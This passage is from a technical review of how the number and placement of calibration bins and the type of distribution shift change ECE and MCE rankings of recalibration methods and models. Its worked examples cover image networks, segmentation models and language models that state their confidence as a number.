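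Nixon and colleagues also varied the number of bins, using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and compared the resulting rankings of the recalibration methods. The mean rank correlation was 0.59 for equal-mass measures and 0.37 for equal-width ones. If these rankings cover the same eight methods, a correlation of 0.37 means that a method typically moves 2.6 places when the number of bins changes, and 0.59 means that it moves 2.1. Shuffling the methods at random would move them 3.2 places. (The formula printed in the paper omits a square and could not give values this low for eight methods, so the figures presumably come from the standard formula.)

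Each number is an average over all the measures with that kind of bin, so neither describes ordinary ECE. The measures that use only top-label confidence, as ECE does, averaged 0.36, while those that use the probabilities of all classes averaged 0.60.

In another experiment, they chose the temperature that minimized each measure in turn, then scored every result by ordinary ECE, which uses equal-width bins. On CIFAR-10, temperatures tuned on equal-width measures had a mean ECE of 0.0097, and those tuned on equal-mass measures had 0.0175. The two sets scored almost the same on a separate control measure, at 0.0035 and 0.0034. Most of the equal-width temperatures' apparent advantage therefore came from tuning and scoring with the same kind of bin.

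Grouping predictions by class can also change which method scores better. On ImageNet, Nixon and colleagues compared ordinary histogram binning with a version that bins each class separately, and each method scored better on the measure that groups predictions the way it does. Ordinary binning cut ordinary ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, while the class-by-class version raised it to 0.083. When they computed ECE separately for each class and averaged the results, the class-by-class version cut the error from 0.224 to 0.156, and ordinary binning cut it to 0.181.

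### Finer bins and a different estimator

Kumar and colleagues measured how one model's calibration error changed as the bins got finer. They used 20,000 ImageNet pictures to recalibrate VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy, by Platt scaling. They used another 5,000 to place equal-mass bins and 25,000 to measure the root-mean-square calibration error. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins, a statistically significant increase. The same thing happened on CIFAR-10.

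Sampling noise also rises with the number of bins, but it could produce the whole increase only if the bins were very fine. If p(1 − p) averages 0.15 across the pictures, noise alone gives an uncorrected root-mean-square error of about 0.01 with 15 bins and 0.025 with 100. Noise could double the measured error only at around 200 bins.

An experiment on one model cannot show a change of ranking, but it suggests how one could happen. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling can output any confidence, so finer bins can always separate predictions that coarser bins averaged together. Histogram binning outputs only a few distinct values, and equal-width bins cannot separate identical confidences, so once each value has its own bin, finer bins do not change the measured error. A comparison with 15 bins may therefore hide more of a scaling method's error than a binning method's. That would fit temperature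 scaling's fall from first to fifth in the CIFAR-10 ranking, since equal-mass bins are much narrower at the top of the scale, where most confidences lie.

Roelofs and colleagues tested whether the choice of estimator affects which recalibration method wins. They applied histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression to each of ten image classifiers, then picked the best method twice, once using 15 equal-width bins and once using the monotonic sweep. The picks differed for three classifiers, even though the test sets held 10,000 or 25,000 images. When they repeated the comparison on random tenths of the data, the picks differed in 22% of cases, or 27% with 10 fixed bins instead of 15.

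Three out of ten is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The disagreement does not show which estimator gave the correct ranking, because nobody knows the networks' true calibration errors. But it is evidence against assuming that any bias in ECE is the same for every method and cancels out in a comparison. As Roelofs and colleagues point out, the bias depends on how the confidences are distributed, and recalibration changes that distribution.

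### Two checks that found stable rankings

*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) studies models that assign a class, such as road, car or pavement, to every pixel of an image. The paper's main results use 50 equal-width bins, but it also reports ECE recomputed with 20, 30 and 40 bins for five recalibration methods on street scenes, aerial photographs of roads and brain scans. The values hardly changed for most methods, and their ranking stayed the same.

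On the street scenes (the Cityscapes dataset), most of the differences between methods are large. The ECE is 0.012 for temperature scaling, 0.016 for a variant that predicts a temperature for each pixel, 0.034 and 0.035 for two more flexible methods, and 0.045 for matrix scaling. Each image also has enough pixels that even 50 bins are usually well filled. On the brain scans, three of the five methods are tied at the reported precision, with an ECE of 0.001, so there is no ranking among them for different bins to change.

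A ranking that is stable across bins can still be uncertain for other reasons. The 95% confidence intervals on the street scenes run from 0.005 to 0.025 for temperature scaling and from 0.005 to 0.029 for the per-pixel variant, so a different sample of streets could easily reverse their order. The check also leaves out equal-mass bins and the 10 or 15 bins that most papers use for ECE.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, varied both the number and the placement of bins. Their model, Laya, reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. It is a language model, but it does not generate text. They sorted 1,065 synthetic questions into four groups by question type and number of options, recalibrated each group separately, and averaged the four ECEs:

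| Binning rule | Original confidences | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-width bins | 0.133 | 0.096 | 0.065 |
| 10 equal-width bins | 0.143 | 0.108 | 0.073 |
| 15 equal-width bins | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.085 |
| 20 equal-width bins | 0.156 | 0.116 | 0.090 |
| 10 equal-mass bins | 0.141 | 0.105 | 0.091 |

Temperature scaling wins in every row, but its lead over isotonic regression shrinks from 0.035 with ten equal-width bins to 0.014 with ten equal-mass bins.

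That lead disappeared in another test in the same paper. To avoid scoring a method on the data used to fit it, Khan and Misri randomly divided the questions into five parts and recalibrated each part using a fit to the other four. All five rows of the table use the same division. When they repeated the ten-bin calculation with ten different divisions, isotonic regression averaged 0.074 and temperature scaling 0.078, which is a tie given standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.006. Platt scaling, which they left out of the binning check, did better than both, averaging 0.046.

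The 0.108 for isotonic regression in the table is almost five standard deviations above its average over the ten divisions. That gap is large for an unlucky division to produce, so the two calculations may differ in some other way. All five binning rules gave the same order, but it did not hold up. The rules were not independent tests, because each one regrouped the same predictions with the same right and wrong answers.

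### What makes a ranking stable

The early and recent findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of comparison. The ranking of models tends to stay the same under new bins if each model is consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident, or if the models' calibration errors differ by much more than the noise. The ranking tends to change when the models have similar calibration errors and are overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

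In Laya's two largest question groups, the ECE with ten bins equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Confidence is too high by 0.225 in the group with at least eleven options and too low by 0.054 in the group with three to five. Within each group, the bins' gaps therefore have the same sign and don't cancel, so merging bins cannot change either ECE. The rise in the average ECE from 0.133 with five bins to 0.143 with ten must come entirely from the two small groups, which have 89 and 25 questions.

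The rule that splitting a bin never lowers ECE also gives a simple test of whether an order is safe. Let F be the finest set of bins under consideration. Merging bins of F can never take model X's ECE below its one-bin value, the absolute difference between its mean confidence and its accuracy. It can never raise model Y's ECE above the value Y has with F. Therefore, if

|mean confidence of X − accuracy of X| > ECE of Y with bins F,

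then X has a higher ECE than Y under F and under every set of bins made by merging bins of F. For Laya's questions with at least eleven options, the original confidences have a one-bin value of 0.225, and temperature scaling gives an ECE of 0.059 with ten bins. No merging of those ten bins can reverse that order. With F set to 60 equal-width bins, one test would cover 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 bins at once. Models that fail the test may still keep their order, but nothing guarantees it. The test also says nothing about whether a new sample would give the same result.

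Much of the instability in the early studies comes from small differences between methods. In the experiments of Nixon and colleagues, histogram binning reduced the CIFAR-10 network's ECE to 0.007. Sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated network with confidences near 0.95 an expected ECE of about 0.007 on 10,000 images with 15 equal-mass bins, and a more confident one would have a lower expected ECE. When several methods score this close to the level expected from noise, much of the difference between them is chance, so changing the bins can change their ranking.

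Another of their experiments supports this explanation. For each of three datasets, they trained ten models with the same architecture and checked how well different measures agreed on the models' ranking. On CIFAR-10, the mean rank correlation was 0.58 among equal-width measures and 0.51 among equal-mass ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that most networks classify almost perfectly, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.12. Ten nearly identical models differ little on such an easy task, so there is little real difference to rank. Equal-width measures agreed slightly better in this experiment, so equal-mass bins are more stable when the number of bins changes, but not in every other respect.

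By contrast, some patient groups in the *KAISEN* audit contained deliberately planted errors, and equal-width and equal-mass ECE gave nearly the same ranking there.

### Language models that answer 90, 95 or 100

Many evaluations of language models ask the model to state its confidence as a number, because the companies that run the models often don't reveal the underlying probabilities. These stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of its answers, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68%. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values.

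With so many answers on one value, a small shift in a bin's edge can move hundreds of them at once. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It says 90 for 300 of them and gets 94% right, says 95 for 400 and gets 89% right, and says 100 for 300 and gets 90% right. The gaps are +0.04, −0.06 and −0.10. With ten equal-width bins, 0.9 lies exactly on an edge, so the result depends on which bin owns the edge:

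| Grouping | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|
| One group for each stated value | 0.066 | 0.100 |
| Ten bins, each including its upper edge | 0.066 | 0.077 |
| Ten bins, each including its lower edge | 0.042 | 0.042 |

If bins include their lower edge, all 1,000 answers fall into the top bin, and the underconfidence at 90 offsets part of the overconfidence at 95 and 100. A competing model that is overconfident by 0.05 at every value has an ECE and MCE of 0.05 under all three rules. It scores worse than the first model under the last rule and better under the other two. Khan and Misri's printed code assigns an edge to the bin below it, and Kumar and colleagues define equal-width bins the same way. With continuous confidences this detail hardly matters, since almost no prediction falls exactly on an edge.

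Dai and Wang recomputed the ECE of two models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They also tried a confidence scale from 0 to 20, which they divided by 20 before binning:

| Model and scale | 10 equal-width | 15 equal-width | 20 equal-width | 10 equal-mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
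| LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.078 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.075 |

The paper's text gives a difference of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins for GPT-5.2 on the 0–100 scale, but the difference between these values is 24%. Other numbers in the paper are also slightly inconsistent. For example, a separate table lists GPT-5.2's ECE on the 0–20 scale with ten equal-width bins as 0.054 instead of 0.051. The direction of the changes is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

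Dai and Wang attribute the changes to answers crossing bin edges. That can happen between 10 and 15 bins, but going from 10 to 20 only cuts each bin in half, so the increase must come from errors that had cancelled inside the wider bins. For GPT-5.2 on the 0–100 scale, the one-bin ECE cannot exceed the equal-mass ECE of 0.051. The gaps in the 20 bins therefore add up to 0.102 in absolute value but to no more than 0.051 when overconfidence and underconfidence are allowed to cancel. This means that whichever of the two has the smaller total must still account for at least a quarter of the 0.102. Some of those gaps are probably chance, because the rarer confidence values have few answers each.

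GPT-5.2 has a lower ECE than LLaMA-4-Maverick on either scale and under every binning rule. Dai and Wang also found that the 0–20 scale had the lowest ECE for every number of bins they tried, but the size of that scale's advantage depends heavily on where the bins are. With ten equal-width bins, switching to the 0–20 scale lowers ECE by about 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and by 0.033 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. With ten equal-mass bins, it lowers ECE by 0.003 for each model, which could easily be chance on 1,000 questions. Dai and Wang's main argument for the shorter scale does not depend on these ECEs, because it uses a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

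One comparison in the table does reverse. With ten equal-width bins, GPT-5.2 on the 0–100 scale and LLaMA-4-Maverick on the 0–20 scale are tied. LLaMA-4-Maverick is ahead with 15 or 20 equal-width bins, and GPT-5.2 is well ahead with equal-mass bins. Someone choosing a combination of model and prompt by ECE alone could pick either, depending on the bins.

Equal-mass bins cause a problem when many answers have the same confidence. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's stated confidence was 95 for about 408 answers in 1,000, but ten equal-mass bins should hold 100 answers each. A program must either split the 408 answers arbitrarily, perhaps by their order in the file, or keep them together and produce fewer, unequal bins. These choices can give different ECEs, so "ten equal-mass bins" doesn't fully specify the calculation.

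When many answers share one confidence value, ECE can also be almost the same whichever bins are used. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 70% of its answers and got 75% of those right. The answers at 100 contribute about 0.17 of its 0.18 ECE. A confidence of 100 can't be too low, so binning can cancel much of this error only if it groups these answers with many underconfident ones.

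The simplest remedy is to replace the bins with one group for each stated value. This removes the arbitrary edges and any cancellation between different values, but leaves some groups very small.

### Rankings by MCE

None of these studies repeats its comparison for MCE. The most direct evidence is still Matsubara and colleagues' test of five image networks, in which AlexNet had the lowest MCE with equal-width bins and the highest with equal-mass bins.

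Indirect evidence also suggests that MCE rankings are less stable than ECE rankings. When Nixon and colleagues changed the number of bins, the mean rank correlation was 0.54 for measures with absolute gaps and 0.43 for measures with squared gaps, which lie between ECE and MCE in the family of norms. Nixon and colleagues still recommend squared gaps, partly because different squared measures agreed better than absolute ones on the order of the ten CIFAR-10 models (0.60 against 0.43). On MNIST the absolute measures agreed better, so their evidence for squaring is mixed.

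Kirscher and colleagues found that ACE, the unweighted average of the gaps, changed more than ECE as they added bins. On the brain scans, the choice between ECE and ACE also determined whether ensemble temperature scaling appeared to improve calibration. This method, which blends temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes, cut the ECE from 0.340 to 0.000 (to three decimals) but raised the ACE from 0.096 to 0.187. Weighting is not the only difference between the two calculations, since the ECE is an average over images with 50 bins and the ACE pools all images into 15. The largest gap cannot be smaller than the mean gap, so the MCE with those 15 bins is at least 0.187 after recalibration, even though the ECE is close to zero.

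MCE works especially poorly for stated confidences. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 used 23 different values, and the three most common covered 83% of its answers. The other 20 values share about 168 answers, or roughly eight each. If a perfectly calibrated model had 20 groups of eight answers at a confidence of 0.6, its largest gap between confidence and accuracy would average about 0.37. If each stated value is its own bin, ranking language models by MCE would mostly reflect chance in the rarely used values.

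### What recent evaluations bin

The 2026 papers described here state their binning rules, but the rules differ. Dai and Wang use ten equal-width bins by default, as do Khan and Misri, while Kirscher and colleagues use 50. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* compares 30 open-weight language models on datasets that range from 421 questions to more than 14,000. It uses the monotonic sweep, which can choose a different number of bins for each model and dataset. ECEs from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when both describe language models answering MMLU questions.

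The choice of confidence score can affect ECE more than the choice of bins. Laya returns both the probability of the top option and a score from 0 to 1 for how concentrated the probabilities are across all the options, and a user might read either as confidence. On the same 1,040 questions, Khan and Misri found an ECE of 0.072 for the top probability and 0.307 for the concentration score. Switching among the five binning rules changed the average ECE of the original confidences by only 0.023. The concentration score ranks answers almost as well as the top probability does, but nothing in its definition makes it match the share of correct answers. Several of the uncertainty measures in the study of 30 language models are also based on how concentrated the probabilities are, so their ECEs need the same caution.

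Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult expert-written questions, reports root-mean-square calibration error instead of ECE. This measure can rank models differently from ECE, as it did for Models A and B, but it also depends on bin edges. For the model that gives confidences of 90, 95 or 100%, the root-mean-square error is 0.070 with one bin per value and 0.042 when all three values share a bin. The competitor that is always overconfident by 0.05 has an error of 0.05 either way, so it still wins with separate bins and loses with a shared bin.

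## Comparing models when the data shift

The comparisons so far tested each model on one kind of data. A model in use soon receives other kinds, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, an illness becomes more common, or people ask a language model about subjects outside its training. After such a change, called distribution shift, the model that had the lower ECE can have the higher one. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes calibration as a property that holds for one distribution, so a classifier is unlikely to stay calibrated on another.

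Data can shift in three main ways:

- In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input keeps the same probability of each label. A clinic might start to see more elderly patients, whose risk at a given age and state of health is what it always was.
- In label shift, also called prior probability shift, some classes become more common, but the inputs within each class look the same. Moreo's example is a pandemic that changes how common a lung infection is among patients who have an X-ray.
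- In conditional shift, the same input has a new probability of each label, for instance because doctors have changed their definition of a disease.

Real shifts often combine these.

### Weights and gaps

ECE depends on each bin's weight and gap, and shift can change either. Let wᵢ and gᵢ be the values for bin i before the shift, and w′ᵢ and g′ᵢ the values afterwards, with the same bin edges both times. Then

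ECE after − ECE before = Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)|gᵢ| + Σ w′ᵢ(|g′ᵢ| − |gᵢ|).

The first sum is the weight part, which is how much ECE would change if the bin counts changed but the gaps didn't. The second sum is the gap part, calculated with the new weights. When weights and gaps both change, this split is partly a convention, because one could instead calculate the gap part with the old weights and get the same total.

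Models A and B, from the worked example with 1,000 predictions each, show what the weight part can do alone. Suppose that harder cases arrive and the counts at the three confidences move from 900, 80 and 20 to 400, 300 and 300, while every gap stays the same:

| Confidence | Count before | Count after | A's gap | Change in A's ECE | B's gap | Change in B's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 900 | 400 | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.025 |
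| 0.85 | 80 | 300 | −0.05 | +0.011 | −0.05 | +0.011 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 300 | −0.40 | +0.112 | −0.05 | +0.014 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | | +0.118 | | 0 |

Model A's ECE rises from 0.021 to 0.139, while Model B's stays at 0.05. The ranking reverses although neither model's calibration curve has changed. A much smaller shift would also reverse it. The two models would tie if predictions at 0.55 rose from 20 to about 95 in 1,000 and the rest kept the same proportions relative to each other.

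The MCEs stay at 0.40 and 0.05, and in this example the risk was visible from them before the shift. If each bin's gap stays fixed and predictions move only among occupied bins, the new ECE is a weighted average of the old absolute gaps. MCE is therefore the highest ECE that such a shift can produce, and ECE reaches it if every prediction moves into the worst bin. Under these conditions, Model B's ECE cannot rise above 0.05.

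Accuracy falls for both models, from 0.913 to 0.661 for A and from 0.884 to 0.750 for B. A drop in accuracy harms calibration only if confidence does not fall with it. Model B loses 13 percentage points of accuracy, but its ECE does not rise because its mean confidence falls by the same amount, from 0.934 to 0.800.

A user can make this forecast without labels from the new data by counting how many new predictions fall in each bin and weighting the old gaps by those counts. But the result relies heavily on bins that used to be sparse. Model B's gap at 0.55 came from 20 predictions and has a standard error of about 0.11. That error hardly affected the model's ECE when the bin's weight was 0.02, but at a weight of 0.30 it makes the forecast uncertain by about 0.03. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) addresses the weighting problem with a measure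 that depends less on how often a model gives each confidence. In the paper's experiments, this measure ranked models more consistently than earlier measures and was more robust to shift.

### When the gaps themselves change

If the counts instead stay at 900, 80 and 20 but Model B's accuracy at 0.95 falls from 0.90 to 0.70, its gap there grows from −0.05 to −0.25 and its ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.23. The weight part of this increase is zero, and the gap part is 0.90 × 0.20, or 0.18. If Model A's gaps stay the same, A is now far better calibrated on average. Model B's old MCE of 0.05 did not predict this change, and choosing B because of it would have been a mistake.

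Covariate shift can cause such changes even though every input keeps its old label probabilities. The accuracy at each confidence is an average over all the inputs that receive it, so it can change when the mix of those inputs changes. In the earlier example, two equally large groups of patients have the same predicted risk of 0.7, and the disease is present in 90 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second. The gap is zero. If the second group grows to 80 percent of the patients while each patient's actual risk stays the same, the overall rate falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, and the ECE and MCE both rise from zero to 0.12.

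The gaps stay fixed only if the shift changes how often the model gives each confidence but not the mix of inputs that receive it. A model that outputs the true probability for every input stays calibrated under covariate shift, but an ECE of zero doesn't show that a model does this. The old data may also have no predictions at some confidences. Models A and B made none between 0.6 and 0.8, so their old results can't be used to estimate the gap for new predictions in that range.

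Reweighting individual inputs is sounder than reweighting bins. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that under covariate shift a user can recover the average loss on new data from old labelled examples by weighting each example by how much more or less common its input has become. The same weighting recovers the sum of residuals in each bin, and therefore the new gaps. In the example with two groups of patients, the weights are 0.4 and 1.6, which give the correct gap of −0.12. In practice the weights are hard to estimate. When Afrin and Shihab estimated them from the text of questions, the method worked on artificial shifts but failed on real ones. They traced the failure to how they had represented the text.

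Label shift creates calibration gaps in even a perfectly calibrated binary model, unless its confidences are all 0 or 1. If pneumonia rises from 20 to 50 percent of X-rayed patients, the odds of the disease quadruple at every confidence. Half of the patients given a prediction of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) are now ill, as are 80 percent of those given 0.5, so both gaps are +0.30. When the new class frequencies are known, the same arithmetic corrects the confidences. Moreo describes a method from 2002 that estimates these frequencies from unlabelled cases by alternately updating them and the predicted probabilities until both stop changing.

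Conditional shift has no such remedy, because unlabelled inputs can look the same after the shift. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without some restriction on how labels can change, any method that lacks labels from the new data has a calibration error of at least 1/4 in one of two situations it cannot tell apart.

### Corrupted images: the early evidence

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known experiments on calibration under shift. The researchers tested whether methods that improve calibration on clean data also improve it on distorted data. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 distorted versions of each test set, using 16 types of distortion (such as blur) at five intensities. They also trained an advertising model on 37 million examples and shifted its data by replacing some categorical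 features with random values. They reported ECE, without stating the number of bins, and the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes.

Each cell below, taken from their tables, gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of a method's ECE over all the shifted versions of a dataset. Dropout here means averaging many predictions made while randomly switching off parts of the network, and an ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

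| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.057, 0.127, 0.288 | 0.057, 0.102, 0.164 | 0.041, 0.097, 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022, 0.049, 0.180 | 0.031, 0.072, 0.129 | 0.055, 0.113, 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.021, 0.034, 0.174 | 0.017, 0.043, 0.109 | 0.043, 0.085, 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.031, 0.037, 0.110 | 0.022, 0.032, 0.053 | 0.044, 0.100, 0.141 |

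On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling beats the ensemble at the lower quartile but is clearly worse at the upper quartile. On the advertising data, it is worse than no recalibration at all three quartiles. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on clean data does not usually carry over to shifted data, because a temperature fitted on clean data gave low ECEs only under small shifts. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, a Bayesian method had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but the best Brier scores when the digits were strongly rotated or moved.

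Accuracy explains only some of this. Ensembles were also the most accurate method on the shifted images, which helps keep confidence and accuracy close. But temperature scaling does not change the network's accuracy, and it still lowers the upper quartile of its ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.288 to 0.180. The tables do not show how much of the rise in ECE comes from changes in the bin weights and how much from wider gaps between confidence and accuracy, but anyone could calculate this from the model predictions that Ovadia and colleagues released.

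Two years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet and 78 shifted datasets, using ECE with 100 equal-mass bins. Seventy-five of the shifted datasets were corrupted copies of ImageNet, and the other three contained newly collected photographs, artistic renditions such as cartoons and sculptures, and images that an earlier network had misclassified. Calibration got worse under corruption in most families, but more slowly in vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which were then new designs that did not use convolutions.

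Minderer and colleagues found that the Pareto-optimal models on ImageNet remained Pareto-optimal on the other datasets. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model is both more accurate and better calibrated. Models can stay Pareto-optimal even when their order by ECE changes, and within most families that order reversed. On clean images, the larger models tended to have slightly higher ECEs. In one pair of vision transformers, the larger had an ECE of 0.017 and the smaller 0.010. Under strong corruption, the larger models were usually better calibrated, especially after temperature scaling.

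The two studies compared different things, which probably accounts for most of their disagreement. Ovadia and colleagues mainly applied different methods to the same kind of network, and many of these methods adjust confidence to suit the clean data. Minderer and colleagues compared families of networks, which differ much more in accuracy. On their shifted datasets, accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated.

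Some of that correlation may come from how ECE is measured. With 100 equal-mass bins and confidences near 0.8, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.016 on the 40,000 clean test images and 0.037 on the 7,500 hardest ones. This noise floor is lower for real networks, especially accurate ones, because many of their confidences are close to 1. Minderer and colleagues observed the effect among related networks on clean ImageNet, where the relationship between ECE and error rate changed from positive to negative depending on the number of bins. The Pareto-optimal models rarely changed, though, and results with the Brier score were similar.

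They also showed how a badly calibrated model can appear to improve under shift. The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family was underconfident on clean images. Corruption makes networks overconfident, so the two errors offset each other and ECE fell as corruption increased. After temperature scaling had removed the underconfidence, this family's ECE rose with corruption, as it did for the other families. A low ECE on one shifted dataset may therefore only mean that the model's existing bias happens to offset the effect of that amount of shift.

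Small differences in ECE hardly mattered for a user who could decline any prediction for a fixed penalty. Minderer and colleagues compared two related networks, one with an error rate 0.08 lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network led to a lower overall penalty as long as the user declined no more than 70 percent of the predictions.

### Scanners, hospitals and other natural shifts

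Artificial corruption is convenient, but results on it may not hold for the shifts users meet. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. In one task, networks graded breast density in images from one type of mammography scanner and then from others. In another, they looked for cancer in tissue samples from hospitals with different staining methods. The study reports the Brier score and ECE, but again doesn't give the number of bins.

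The ranking of methods often changed between familiar and shifted data. On five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on the original data. The clearest case was a variant of temperature scaling in which they fitted the temperature on the usual held-out images plus a small number of unrelated pictures of textures, labelled as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks but sometimes made it substantially worse on familiar images.

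The texture pictures raise the fitted temperature, which lowers every confidence. This helps when shift has made a model overconfident. When it has not, lowering confidence does harm by making the model underconfident, much as the EfficientNet family originally was. Temperature does not affect accuracy, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. Accuracy also explains little of the advantage of a training method that combines two penalties on high confidence. Without recalibration, that method had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, although its accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training.

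Models built on large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever recalibration method followed. The improvement was especially large in the Brier score, which also depends on accuracy, so part of the improvement reflects higher accuracy.

For ensembles, recalibrating each network before averaging gave the lower ECE on shifted data, but recalibrating after averaging often gave the lower ECE on the original data. Choosing between the two procedures by ECE on the original data would therefore often have led to the worse choice for shifted data. The texture pictures, which helped single models, often made ensembles worse. Averaging several networks already tends to lower confidence, so lowering it further may make the ensemble underconfident.

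### Can training data predict what shift will do?

Ideally, a user could predict from the old data which model will handle the shift best. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested 40 measures for this purpose, including ECE and MCE with equal-width bins. They calculated each measure on the CIFAR-10 training images, then checked how well it predicted each network's loss of accuracy on corrupted or perturbed images. They did not measure calibration on the shifted images, so their results cover only how well ECE and MCE predict lost accuracy.

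They scored each measure by comparing networks that differed in one training setting at a time. A score of 1 means that the measure always puts the networks in the right order, 0 means that it is uninformative, and −1 means that it always reverses them. The outcome below is the drop in accuracy from the training images to each test set, averaged over three network designs:

| Measure on training images | Clean test images | Corrupted images | Perturbed images |
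|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| MCE | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

MCE is the better predictor in every column, but still a weak one. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.20 means it orders 60 percent of pairs correctly. When the outcome was the drop from clean test images to corrupted ones, its score fell to 0.12, about the same as the 0.11 for ECE.

Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to pick one network from a set. They scored the choices by regret, which is 0 for the best possible choice and 1 for the worst. Choosing the lowest ECE gave an average regret of 0.21, far better than a random choice (0.39) but slightly worse than choosing the highest accuracy on clean validation images (0.18). After they removed what the network's training loss and error rate already predicted, the regret rose to 0.31 for ECE and 0.38 for MCE, which made MCE hardly better than a random choice.

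The networks in this test had fitted their training images almost perfectly, with an average cross-entropy loss of at most 0.01. The loss on an example is at least one minus the probability of the right class, and ECE cannot exceed the average of that quantity. Every network therefore had a training ECE of at most 0.01, and the differences in ECE mostly reflected how closely each network had fitted the data. Nakai and colleagues had not fixed the loss limit in advance, and some of their comparisons reversed without it. The benchmark is thus weak support for using the old MCE as a warning. It also does not test the case of Models A and B, where a bin with a large gap on ordinary test data becomes important because more predictions fall into it after the shift.

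### Language models outside their usual domains

For language models, shift usually means a new subject, task or language. Afrin and Shihab studied thirteen models acting as judges, which read another model's answer and state the probability that it is correct. Most were small (1 to 9 billion parameters), and one was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The answers came from eight domains, including mathematics, computer code and summaries. In 1,176 transfers, they recalibrated a judge's probabilities on one domain and tested them on another. Their main measures were Brier score and log loss. They also calculated ECE with four equal-mass bins, but treated it as secondary because each test had only 24 answers.

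In theory, the difference in accuracy between two domains cannot reliably predict how well a recalibration will transfer. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and these match the fractions that are correct in the old domain. In one new domain these fractions are unchanged, and in another they are swapped. Half of all answers are correct in every domain, so the difference in accuracy is zero in both cases, but the calibration error is 0 in the first new domain and 1/2 in the second.

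In the experiments, too, the difference in accuracy was only weakly correlated with the outcome of the transfer. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model had written the answers. A few labels from the new domain were much more useful. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 of them had a harm rate of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted on the old domain.

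*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports the most extreme deterioration, in a small classifier that reads a video-language model's internal activity and estimates whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The classifier's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on three familiar evaluations and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Its accuracy on that benchmark was 14 percent with the old decision threshold and 87 percent with a threshold chosen for the new data. These add up to about 100 percent, as they would if the old threshold had put nearly every case in the wrong class. Recalibration, which needed labels, helped when the share of positive cases had changed but made accuracy slightly worse when it had not.

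Whether a ranking holds when the data shift seems to depend on the method and the size of the shift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares two versions of a recalibration method using ECE and the Brier score. The version that uses the model's own word probabilities had a strong ECE on familiar data, but a worse average than the other version under shifts in language, mathematics and question answering. When transferred between mathematical tasks, it did worse than the raw probabilities it was meant to improve.

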